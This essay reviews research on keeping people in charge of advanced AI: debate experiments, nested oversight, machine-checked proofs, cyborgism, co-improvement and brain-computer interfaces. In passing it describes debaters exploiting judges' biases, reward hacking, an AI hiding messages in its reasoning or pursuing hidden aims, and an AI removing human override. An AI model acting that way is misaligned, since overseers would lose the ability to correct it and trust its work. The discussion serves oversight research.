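Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier studies of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study found that when nothing was hidden from the judges, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer directly.

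Later experiments have tested judges who start with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges assess claims about COVID-19. The accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when a single AI adviser argued against what they believed. Judges who heard a debate were more accurate than those who heard a single adviser, and the difference was larger among judges with mainstream views.

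Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments in front of human judges. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each copy spoke three times, using at most 100 words a turn. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

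Guessing between two options would score 50 per cent on average, so about half of the gain from debate only brought judges up to that level. On related questions that the debate had not covered, the gain was about half as large and could be due to chance. Still, combining many weak judgements can produce a much more accurate one. If 101 judges were each right 57.6 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. In the experiment, weighted voting by groups raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

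Judges who share a bias do not err independently, and a debater could learn to exploit the bias. Voudouris and others argued in 2026 that a diverse jury might reduce this risk, and Carro and colleagues found some support for this in their study of panels. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer, while in diverse panels the reverse was true. Replacing human judges with weaker AI models was less reliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance.

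### When the better talker is wrong

A persuasive falsehood can win a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rhetoric helps. Each of the 369 participants read and judged an AI debate about a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or repeating an early point to fix it in the judge's mind. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick, whichever suspect it was accusing. The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

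Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none of them against the debater, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have less effect. But training selects tricks in much the same way, because a debater rewarded for winning will repeat the tricks that help it win.

Supporters of debate can answer that the honest side may use the same tricks. If both sides do, the effects might cancel, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave the trick to only one side. Recent training experiments give supporters a better answer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and others, the first to show that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on feedback from an AI. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without doing what its developers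 wanted. In another 2026 experiment, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical problems, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### A widening gap

All this evidence comes from particular pairs of overseers and AIs, but the gap in ability between people and AI is growing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap widens, using weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones. It rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one. Skill at an oversight task rose with general ability only over a middle range. It was flat among models too weak to do the task at all and among models that had mastered it.

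Engels also analysed nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Across a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
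| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger. Adding smaller steps doesn't solve the problem, because each added step can also fail. Two steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time give 64 per cent overall, and four steps would do better only if each succeeded more than about 89 per cent of the time.

The overseers here were AIs, so the numbers don't apply directly to people. People may fare worse in one respect, because developers can train a better AI overseer for each new generation of models, while unaided human ability stays roughly the same. The help people get therefore has to keep improving.

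### Proofs that nobody has to believe

In mathematics, a computer can check the work. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Persuasive wording does not affect the result. Errors also do not build up as they do in amplification, because the program checks every step exactly, however long the proof is. People can therefore rely on proofs they could not have found or followed, including recent AI results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

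Somebody still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI held back the announcement to complete the Lean version, and finished the Yang–Mills part on 16 October. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post about the announcement, found it unclear exactly what OpenAI had proved. It first suggested that "existence" might apply only to a small volume of space, then accepted a reader's point that OpenAI appeared to mean the much harder case of unlimited space. Lean can't settle a question like that because it checks the formal statement, not the announcement's description of it.

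Most questions supervisors ask have no formal statement. A proof could show that a program never exceeds a given dose of a drug, but not that the dose is right for the patient.

Machine checking also doesn't show whether anyone understands the result. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, was not happy about the news. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he explained that when people solve a problem, they also share the thinking that led them to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution itself.

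People can learn to understand such work afterwards. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz worked with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra to study OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. She then explained the proof in whiteboard talks. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson says she probably now understands it as well as anyone. But this took the attention of some of the field's leading specialists, and few proofs will get that much attention.

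The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now ask authors to show that they understand their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the 2027 committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. Talks are of little use if the speakers can't answer basic questions, so each submission must include a video in which at least one author explains the work. The call for papers sets the video's length at 20 to 30 minutes and requires every listed author to be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

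Reviewers still judge the paper, but they may watch the video if they suspect that an AI wrote the paper and that the authors couldn't present it properly. A published proof used to show both that a result is true and that its authors know why, but this arrangement separates the two.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step works. Understanding would be harder to fake under live questioning. But STOC's public list of submissions has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, and a 25-minute conversation about each would take nearly 700 hours.

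## How can people and AI do research as one system?

Some researchers would rather have people take part in every step of research with AI than study the results afterward, as a mathematician might study an AI's finished proof. That way, people's understanding grows along with the result. In cyborgism, proposed in 2023, a person steers a language model almost paragraph by paragraph. Co-improvement, proposed in 2025, would have people and AI systems work as colleagues on building better AI.

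### Why cyborgism avoided agents

In *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus (2023) wanted to speed up alignment research before anyone built an AI that could take control from humanity. OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would do more and more of this research while people mostly oversaw them. Kees and janus feared that carrying out such a plan would help create an AI capable of taking control.

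Their argument starts with base models, which have learned only to predict how a text continues and haven't had the later training from human feedback that turns a language model into an assistant. GPT-3, the model janus knew best, could write fluently about almost anything but made a poor researcher. It didn't reliably pursue a goal, lost track of long documents, had no information about its circumstances beyond the prompt, and behaved erratically. An automated research assistant would need these faults fixed. But a system that pursues goals steadily, keeps track of long plans, has information about its situation and rarely makes mistakes is also much closer to one that could escape human control. Kees and janus thought an AI that only answers questions would be little better, since a good one needs most of the same abilities.

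They also expected the benefits to be brief. An agent with these faults would be useful only for narrow tasks, and by the time it could transform research, it would be nearly capable enough to be a threat.

The same faults can help a researcher who is short of ideas. A company needs even its chatbot's worst answers to be acceptable, but the researcher cares only about the best one. If one in 20 continuations contains a useful idea, 50 independent attempts have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one. A base model can also start afresh on a problem each time, write from any point of view and reason from premises that a person would struggle to take seriously. Training from human feedback makes a model's answers more alike, so Kees and janus preferred models without it. The researcher still has to recognise a useful idea among the 50 attempts, just as a human-AI team needs a referee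 who can tell which partner is right.

### Steering by selection

The main tool of cyborgism is Loom, an interface that janus built for GPT-3. The user writes an opening and the model produces several continuations. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for more continuations from there. Loom saves the rejected continuations as branches of a tree, so the user can return to any earlier point and follow a different branch. By janus's account, janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes 100 or more, and seldom went more than a paragraph before choosing again. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

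Selection steers the model because the model predicts each continuation from the earlier text in the branch. Keeping a paragraph makes similar paragraphs more likely to follow. Someone who picks one of eight continuations ten times in a row has selected one path out of about a billion without writing a word. But janus also noticed that a user can control any feature of the text, but only a few at once. If a paragraph has an even chance of being correct, of being relevant and of being in the right style, then on average one in eight will be all three. Controlling ten such features would take about 1,000 continuations for each choice.

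*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a beginner's guide to the method, describes users who generated five to ten continuations near the start of a tree, for variety, and fewer than three further down. It recommends fiction because a story can still work after an unexpected turn, whereas one false claim in a scientific paper can lead the model to write more of them. Users also need to know the subject well enough to write a good opening and spot invented facts. Some users explored with a base model and then developed the best ideas with an ordinary assistant.

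In Baum and Laux's terms, a Loom user is a gate, because the text stops until the user chooses a continuation. The arrangement is also hybrid, because the user's ideas take shape through the model's writing. Kees and janus nevertheless claimed that the human is "the only one steering". A base model predicts what comes next and never makes a worse prediction now to steer the text later. It contributes thoughts but no aims, so the system's aims have to come from the person. An agent would bring its own aims, hidden in its network, and could nudge the work towards them at many points without anyone noticing.

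GPT-3 was too weak to help much with alignment research directly, and janus valued the experience mainly as a way to learn about language models. The experience led janus to write about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model does better by writing out its reasoning. That was in 2020, two years before most researchers recognised the technique's importance. Kees and janus acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal. They did not compare Loom users with researchers who used language models in the ordinary way.

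### Does the person keep control?

In the comments on *Cyborgism*, readers challenged the claim about steering. One objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. The respondent agreed and said that answering this question was critical, because the whole point was to find systems in which the person stays fully in control. That is a reasonable research aim, but by accepting the objection, the respondent conceded that the original claim had not been established.

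Another reader supported cyborgism but thought the claim was false unless qualified, because some of the steering happens inside each continuation, and the characters a model writes can pursue goals. A user with eight continuations can choose which one to keep, but if all eight lean towards the same conclusion, choosing among them won't remove the slant.

The model also influences its user. Someone who had used a similar tool described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned that lines from invented characters could hurt, especially when the user had slept too little. janus replied that they had felt the same loss and had designed interfaces to encourage it. Seeing several continuations side by side helped, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. That should protect a user against a single persuasive line, but again not against a slant that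 all the continuations share.

One commenter predicted that a failed cyborg would look more like a human and an AI developing new aims that neither had at the start than like a machine taking over. The commenter still thought this would be easier to manage in many ways than a misaligned agent, because it would happen gradually.

The other main worry was that tools for alignment research would also help people build more powerful AI. Kees and janus had already called this the weakest part of their plan. They hoped for some protection because alignment research was wordy and philosophical, while most AI research proceeded by trial and error. They also proposed to avoid public demonstrations, restrict access to the tools if necessary, and shut the project down if the risk grew too great. They admitted that these protections would probably work less well as the tools became more useful.

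Kees and janus's own project could also drift towards building agents. They compared an AI tool to a missile, which becomes much more accurate once it can steer itself. A record of a person's choices in Loom would be good data for training an AI to make those choices, and they expected a strong temptation to use it this way.

### Pantheon and the cyborg period

Loom takes a lot of effort to use because users must adapt to an unfamiliar kind of model. *Pantheon Interface* (2024) describes a later tool from the cyborgism project in which the AI prompts the person. The user types a stream of short thoughts, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions and comments. Each of the standard daemons drafts a long list of possible responses and narrows it to one. The user can open any comment to see the text that produced it.

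Pantheon's makers had hoped to use base models for the daemons, but the models produced nonsense when given the user's writing, which looked nothing like the text they had been continuing. The makers switched to ordinary chat models for the daemons and kept a base model only to predict the user's next thought. By switching, they gave up much of the safety argument for cyborgism, which depended on avoiding models trained with human feedback.

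They also moved part of the selection from the person to the machine. A Loom user sees all the continuations and discards most of them, whereas a daemon discards most of its questions before the user sees any. One early user looked through the rejected questions and often preferred them to the ones the daemons had asked. One of the makers had also noticed this, and explained that the daemons favoured surprising questions to avoid repeating themselves. Still, Pantheon leaves the writing to the user, who can ignore every comment. Its makers offered it as an experiment and reported no test of whether it improved anyone's thinking.

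All this assumes that people have something to add. A field's "cyborg period" is the time when people and AI together outperform either alone. Before it, AI helps little, if at all, and after it the person's contribution is negligible or harmful, as happened in chess. Fields can enter and leave this period at different times, and some may skip it.

People who use the idea of a cyborg period think it could be important even if it is short. Mixed teams would be more capable than people had ever been, and people would still influence what the teams did. The most important decisions about advanced AI might therefore be made during this period. The order in which fields change also matters. If mixed teams make rapid progress in alignment before AI can do most other AI research alone, people will have more time to use what they learn.

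### The case for co-improvement

By late 2025, leading companies were openly aiming for AI that improves itself. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argued against this goal from inside one of those companies, Meta. They expect AI to surpass people at every measurable task in the long run. In the meantime, they want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, and they list the work that the two would share:

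| Stage of research | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Identify current failures, set goals and suggest unexplored directions |
| Building a test | Decide what success would look like and how to measure it |
| Finding a method | Propose algorithms, model designs and training data |
| Running experiments | Plan them, write the code and carry them out |
| Studying the results | Look for patterns in successes and failures, then revise the approach |
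| Safety | Develop and test safety methods, values and constitutions |

This goes further than Licklider's partnership because the AI also helps set the goals, which cyborgism left entirely to the person.

Today's models are useful to researchers mostly as a by-product of their general ability. AI became much better at programming after developers worked on that skill specifically, and Weston and Foerster expect collaboration to improve in the same way. They propose new tests of how well a model works with researchers, and training data to improve its scores.

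They expect this to be faster because AI cannot yet do the whole job and because people and AI are good at different things. Major advances in AI have often paired a new method with new data. In one of their examples, researchers needed both ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. People found these pairings only after years of smaller results and dead ends, so working with capable AI should help them find the next one sooner.

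Weston and Foerster argue that joint research is safer because people can see the work as it develops and redirect it. An AI told to "solve AI" by itself might settle on a version of the goal that ignores human needs. They also hope that AI could become good enough at theory to help people build provably safe systems.

Weston and Foerster's paper contains no experiments, and its claim about speed is more open to doubt than its claim about safety. The claim about speed requires teams of people and AI to do better research than AI alone, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams on average did worse than the stronger partner alone. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Once people no longer speed up the research, speed will be a reason to leave them out, while safety will still be a reason to keep them involved.

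The safety claim assumes that the people in the team understand the work well enough to redirect it, but the work becomes harder to understand as the AI improves. Weston and Foerster say that their approach, if it succeeds, would probably produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, as the rival approach would. They want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but such a system would not need people to improve itself.

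### The case for self-improving AI

Foerster co-wrote *The AI Scientist* (2024), an attempt to automate scientific research completely. Another co-author, Jeff Clune, later co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and relieve poverty, and that these benefits outweigh the dangers. Clune also thinks that someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who do it.

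Neither argument counts against co-improvement, which Clune does not discuss. Superintelligence would bring the benefits by either route. And if self-improving AI is bound to arrive, involving people in the research that leads to it could be a good way to influence the result. Clune would have a stronger case if the fully automated route were certain to reach superintelligence first, because careful people would then need to be working on that route, but Clune doesn't argue this.

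A third argument, that removing people from part of safety research may make AI safer, is more of a challenge. Clune and others at the company have developed methods that search automatically for a model's surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then correct. An automated search can try far more attacks than a team of people could. People would still have to decide which of the behaviours it found were failures, but that is a much smaller role than Weston and Foerster have in mind.

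In *Import AI 437* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls co-improvement a sensible goal but doubts that the world will take this collaborative route. He wonders whether its advocates are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and thinks automated AI research is probably imminent. His objection concerns what developers are likely to do and leaves open whether co-improvement would be safer if they tried it.

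### What researchers gain from AI

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people still have a role in research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

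Those weaknesses affect the first and fifth stages in Weston and Foerster's table, choosing a problem and studying the results. A model that can't recognise a colleague's better draft would also be hard to work with. But Epoch tested the models alone, so its results don't show how much a team of people and AI would gain.

The gap may not last, either. In an earlier round in October, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model covered about half the remaining distance to a perfect score in less than a month. The two November models roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks evidently don't measure something that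 matters in the group's daily work.

AI has already changed where scientists spend their effort. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data from 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini and a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The delays had moved to physical experiments and to checking, including checking the AI's output.

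Suppose a laboratory generates ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by 12 a month instead of two. More ideas help only if the laboratory gets better at choosing which to test. This favours designs that improve people's judgement over designs that just give them more material. AI research may be less limited by physical experiments, since many of its experiments run on computers, but somebody still has to check the results.

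The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. Cyborgism's supporters had hoped that a model's odd suggestions would instead lead people to thoughts they would never have had alone. The survey is not a fair test of that hope, because few of these scientists are likely to have used base models. But it suggests that ordinary AI assistance won't make research more adventurous by itself.

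People do not always supply the goals, either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that the scientists often ask the AI which directions to investigate. For specific research questions, they typically bring their own question or idea and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. So in practice the AI helps to set the broad direction, which Weston and Foerster would welcome and Kees and janus wanted to avoid.

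The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. They may have checked the other responses outside the conversation, but these follow-ups were still far less frequent than the constant selection that Loom requires.

### Two routes to a proof

In mathematics, a large group of AI agents and a mixed team of people and AI worked on the Navier–Stokes equations within a few months of each other. One of the Millennium Prize problems is, in essence, whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys these equations must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin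 your career?* (2026). If every agent worked the whole time, that equals about a century of continuous work by one agent.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. On 20 November, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* that computers can check both proofs. The mixed team published ten weeks after the earlier result, but its Navier–Stokes result is stronger, because a force of zero is also a smooth force.

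Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

What the comparison shows depends on who is right about credit. If Buckmaster is right, the agents developed an idea that came from people working with AI, so a mixed team contributed to the September proof. If OpenAI is right, its agents may have found the decisive idea without such help.

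Settling the dispute would not show which way of working is better. The two groups proved different results with different models and probably very different amounts of computing. Buckmaster and Alpöge started before September, but could read OpenAI's proof before they finished their own. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts of either kind failed. A fair test would give both kinds of team the same unsolved problems, models and budget, and record who contributed each idea.

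Without such a record, readers can't tell much from a joint credit about who did what. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to Claude and Alpöge together. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) adds that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. At one line a second, reading the original would take about 200 days without a break, and reading the shorter version about 21 hours. Alpöge cannot have chosen each line the way a Loom user chooses each paragraph.

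## Would linking brains to AI keep people in charge?

A person using AI through a screen and keyboard can read and choose only a small part of what it produces. Some well-known technologists want to replace the screen and keyboard with a brain-computer interface, which they hope would connect people to AI closely enough that they could keep up with it.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 and has said that its purpose is to help with AI alignment. Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine story about the company's first patient, reports that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. The most detailed account of how this would work is second-hand, from the blogger Tim Urban, whom the pseudonymous writer niplav quotes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. Musk described to Urban an extra layer of the mind, made of AI, that would feel like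 part of the person. Someone whose AI layer had solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry", not that some region of their brain is hungry.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which has the same title as Vance's story. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". His argument doesn't depend on speed, and he counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merging. He also thought the merge had already begun, because people take instructions from their phones and social media feeds determine how they feel. Those examples count against him, since the people in them are joined to machines but not in charge of them.

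Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, makes the argument that depends most on speed. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a 2024 interview that people improve slowly while AI improves fast, so AI will end up far ahead. Even if it neither killed anyone nor served a dictator, he argued, people would live like pets, with no say over the future. Buterin thinks it is obvious that some superintelligence will run the world, and he would rather it were a human one. Brain-computer interfaces would be an early step, cutting the time it takes a person and a machine to communicate from seconds to milliseconds. He admits that he could be totally wrong about the route and would like people to explore about ten routes at once.

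niplav cites a division of the possible benefits of linking brains to AI into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. Enhancement would make people more capable, for instance by letting them hold 11 items in mind instead of seven. Merging would make a person part of the AI system. Alignment aid would use brain recordings to teach an AI what people want. This last use needs only a device that reads from the brain, while the other two would probably also need one that writes to it.

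### What the devices do now

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and a robot threads its flexible electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire. To set the system up, a paralysed person tries to move a hand towards targets on a screen, and a program called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which movements. In a simple decoder, every neuron has a weight. If a neuron with a weight of 0.2 fires ten extra spikes a second when the person tries to move right, it adds 2 centimetres a second to the cursor's rightward speed. The decoder adds up the contributions of all the recorded neurons.

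Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024. It had more than 30 participants by late November 2026, when American regulators allowed it to start a larger "pivotal" trial, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible for the new trial. The implant is still experimental. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported that only about a hundred people across all companies had received an implanted interface in a clinical trial by October.

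The benefits for these patients can be large. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who has used a speech implant independently every day for two years. In Neuralink's trials, some participants type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026).

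An implant of this kind with a thousand electrodes captures at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, according to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, a company with a rival method. That is enough to move a cursor, but thoughts are spread across the whole brain. Aleph sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Bridge Neurotech, which has raised $13.5 million, wants to build a wearable device on the same principle. Neither company's method would need surgery, but blood flow responds a second or more after neurons fire, which is too slow for the millisecond timescale Buterin describes.

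Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, raised $252 million in a funding round that included OpenAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), published in January, promises interfaces that would carry much more information per second. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons using ultrasound, and molecules in place of electrodes (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests brain computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026)). By October the company had not said publicly what the interface would be used for. Another start-up, Subsense, is working with nanoparticles and was still experimenting on mice in September, according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026).

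Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or does something. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, Blindsight, uses a chip with 1,680 stimulation channels (Neurotech Reports). If each channel produced a separate point of light, the picture would have about as many points as a 41-by-41 grid. That could help a blind person find a doorway, but it is very far from delivering an AI's reasoning as a thought.

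### Four things a brain could supply

Supporters of merging rarely say what the human part of the merged system would do. niplav found no clear published explanation and considered whether the brain could supply the AI with values, approval, thinking or actions.

If the brain supplied values, the AI would show a person possible outcomes, read from their brain how desirable each one seemed, and then look for ways to reach the most desirable. niplav doubts that the brain keeps its ultimate values separate from its habits and its plans for achieving other things, so there may be no distinct signal of those values to read. Training an AI to maximise such a signal would also encourage reward hacking, in which the AI raises the signal without bringing about the outcomes the person values. An AI able to write to the brain might, for example, simply stimulate the feeling of approval.

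If the brain supplied approval, the person would follow the AI's thinking as it happened and object to anything suspicious, such as an attempt to hide messages in its reasoning. The person would be a gate if the AI had to wait for them and a switch if it didn't. People already attempt a slower version of this oversight by reading what models write, and both versions work only if the AI's thinking is available in a form that people can understand.

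A more unusual possibility is for people to do some of the AI's thinking. Developers could leave out the part of an AI that seemed most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and have people with implants do that work while the AI handled the short term. They could also keep the AI from forming detailed models of people, which it would need for manipulation, and have human participants supply that knowledge when a task required it. The AI could not easily do without these people because it would lack an ability they had. But its developers could add that ability, and would be tempted to as soon as a rival did.

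Lastly, the person could supply actions by overriding the AI's choices. niplav thinks this would give the AI a strong incentive to remove the person's control, unless something else gave it an incentive to keep that control in place.

People do not need an implant to rate outcomes, read an AI's reasoning, make long-term plans or press a stop button. niplav therefore concludes that most proposals for merging people with AI amount to faster interaction, which will not align an AI if slower interaction of the same kind would not.

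### A robot that watched for "wrong"

The best case for a brain implant or head-worn sensor would be that it picks up something people cannot easily type. Joseph DelPreto and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a simple version in 2018. A robot had to choose between three targets on a mock aircraft body, and it chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Seven untrained volunteers watched it while wearing caps that recorded electrical activity through the scalp. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal within a fraction of a second, without deliberate effort. If the computer detected this signal, the robot stopped, and the volunteer steered it to the right target with hand gestures, which the computer read from muscle activity in the forearm. With this help, the robot reached the correct target more than 97 per cent of the time.

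The volunteers acted as switches, and the brain signals let them do so faster. Much of the control came from muscle signals, however, so the improvement can't be attributed to brain signals alone. The volunteers also knew which target was right. A supervisor who doesn't notice an error produces no error signal, and noticing errors is most of the difficulty in supervising advanced AI. Amplification methods try to help supervisors notice them.

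Supporters of alignment aid hope to learn much more from the brain than whether a person thinks an answer is wrong. A person who rates an answer usually gives it one number, although they may have found it funny, slightly cruel and unconvincing at once. Brain recordings might capture these reactions separately and give an AI a fuller picture of what people care about. Researchers would first have to match each person's signals to the feelings that person reports. They would also need to show that the recordings add something that a longer, much cheaper questionnaire could not.

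Specialists who have considered such plans worry that they won't be ready in time. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour meeting at which 16 researchers sorted the possibilities into six categories, including using brain signals to reward an AI during training. They judged that the approaches most likely to help with alignment were also the least feasible and would take the longest, and that some might not be ready before AI reached human level. These rankings are only rough opinions, because they were made quickly by small groups that each chose which question to rank. But the state of the devices nearly four years later gives little reason to think the participants were too pessimistic.

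### Ten bits per second

Engineers measure the speed of an interface in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen carries ten bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor in October 2026, up from 10.39. The new record is equivalent to choosing among 1,024 squares slightly more than once per second. Łysoń warns that such figures are hard to compare between systems.

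Typing and speech can be roughly compared by converting words to bits. English text carries about one bit per character, since much of it is predictable, and a word has about five characters.

| Activity | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Typing with an implant, 40 words a minute | 3 bits per second |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Fast typing by hand, 120 words a minute | 10 bits per second |
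| Neuralink's cursor record | 11 bits per second |
| Conversation, 140 words a minute | 12 bits per second |

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that the similarity of such numbers is not a coincidence. They estimated that people act at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and solving puzzles, although their senses take in about a billion bits per second. If they are right, the limit is how fast people think, and most of a faster channel's capacity would go unused. They suggested that an implant would let Musk communicate with a computer no faster than he could by telephone.

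Neuralink's results fit this estimate. Its participants have caught up with people who use a mouse, a great achievement for someone who is paralysed, but they have not gone far beyond them. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second for its implant. This measures how much information the device can carry, and a person would still have to decide what to send.

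One reply is that the estimate counts only deliberate choices. The brain handles far more than 10 bits per second when it keeps someone upright on a moving bus, and an interface might draw on activity that never becomes a choice. This is a good defence of alignment aid, which would use people's reactions whether or not they could put them into words. It is a weaker defence of merging, because staying in charge requires making decisions, and the estimate is that people make them slowly.

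A faster channel between a person and an AI may add little. Suppose a reviewer spends 40 seconds reading an AI's proposal, 15 seconds thinking about it and 5 seconds typing an answer. A perfect brain-reading device would remove the 5 seconds of typing, so the reviewer could handle about 65 proposals an hour instead of 60. To save more time, the device would have to put the proposal into the reviewer's mind faster than the reviewer can read, and nobody has shown that a person could absorb it that quickly.

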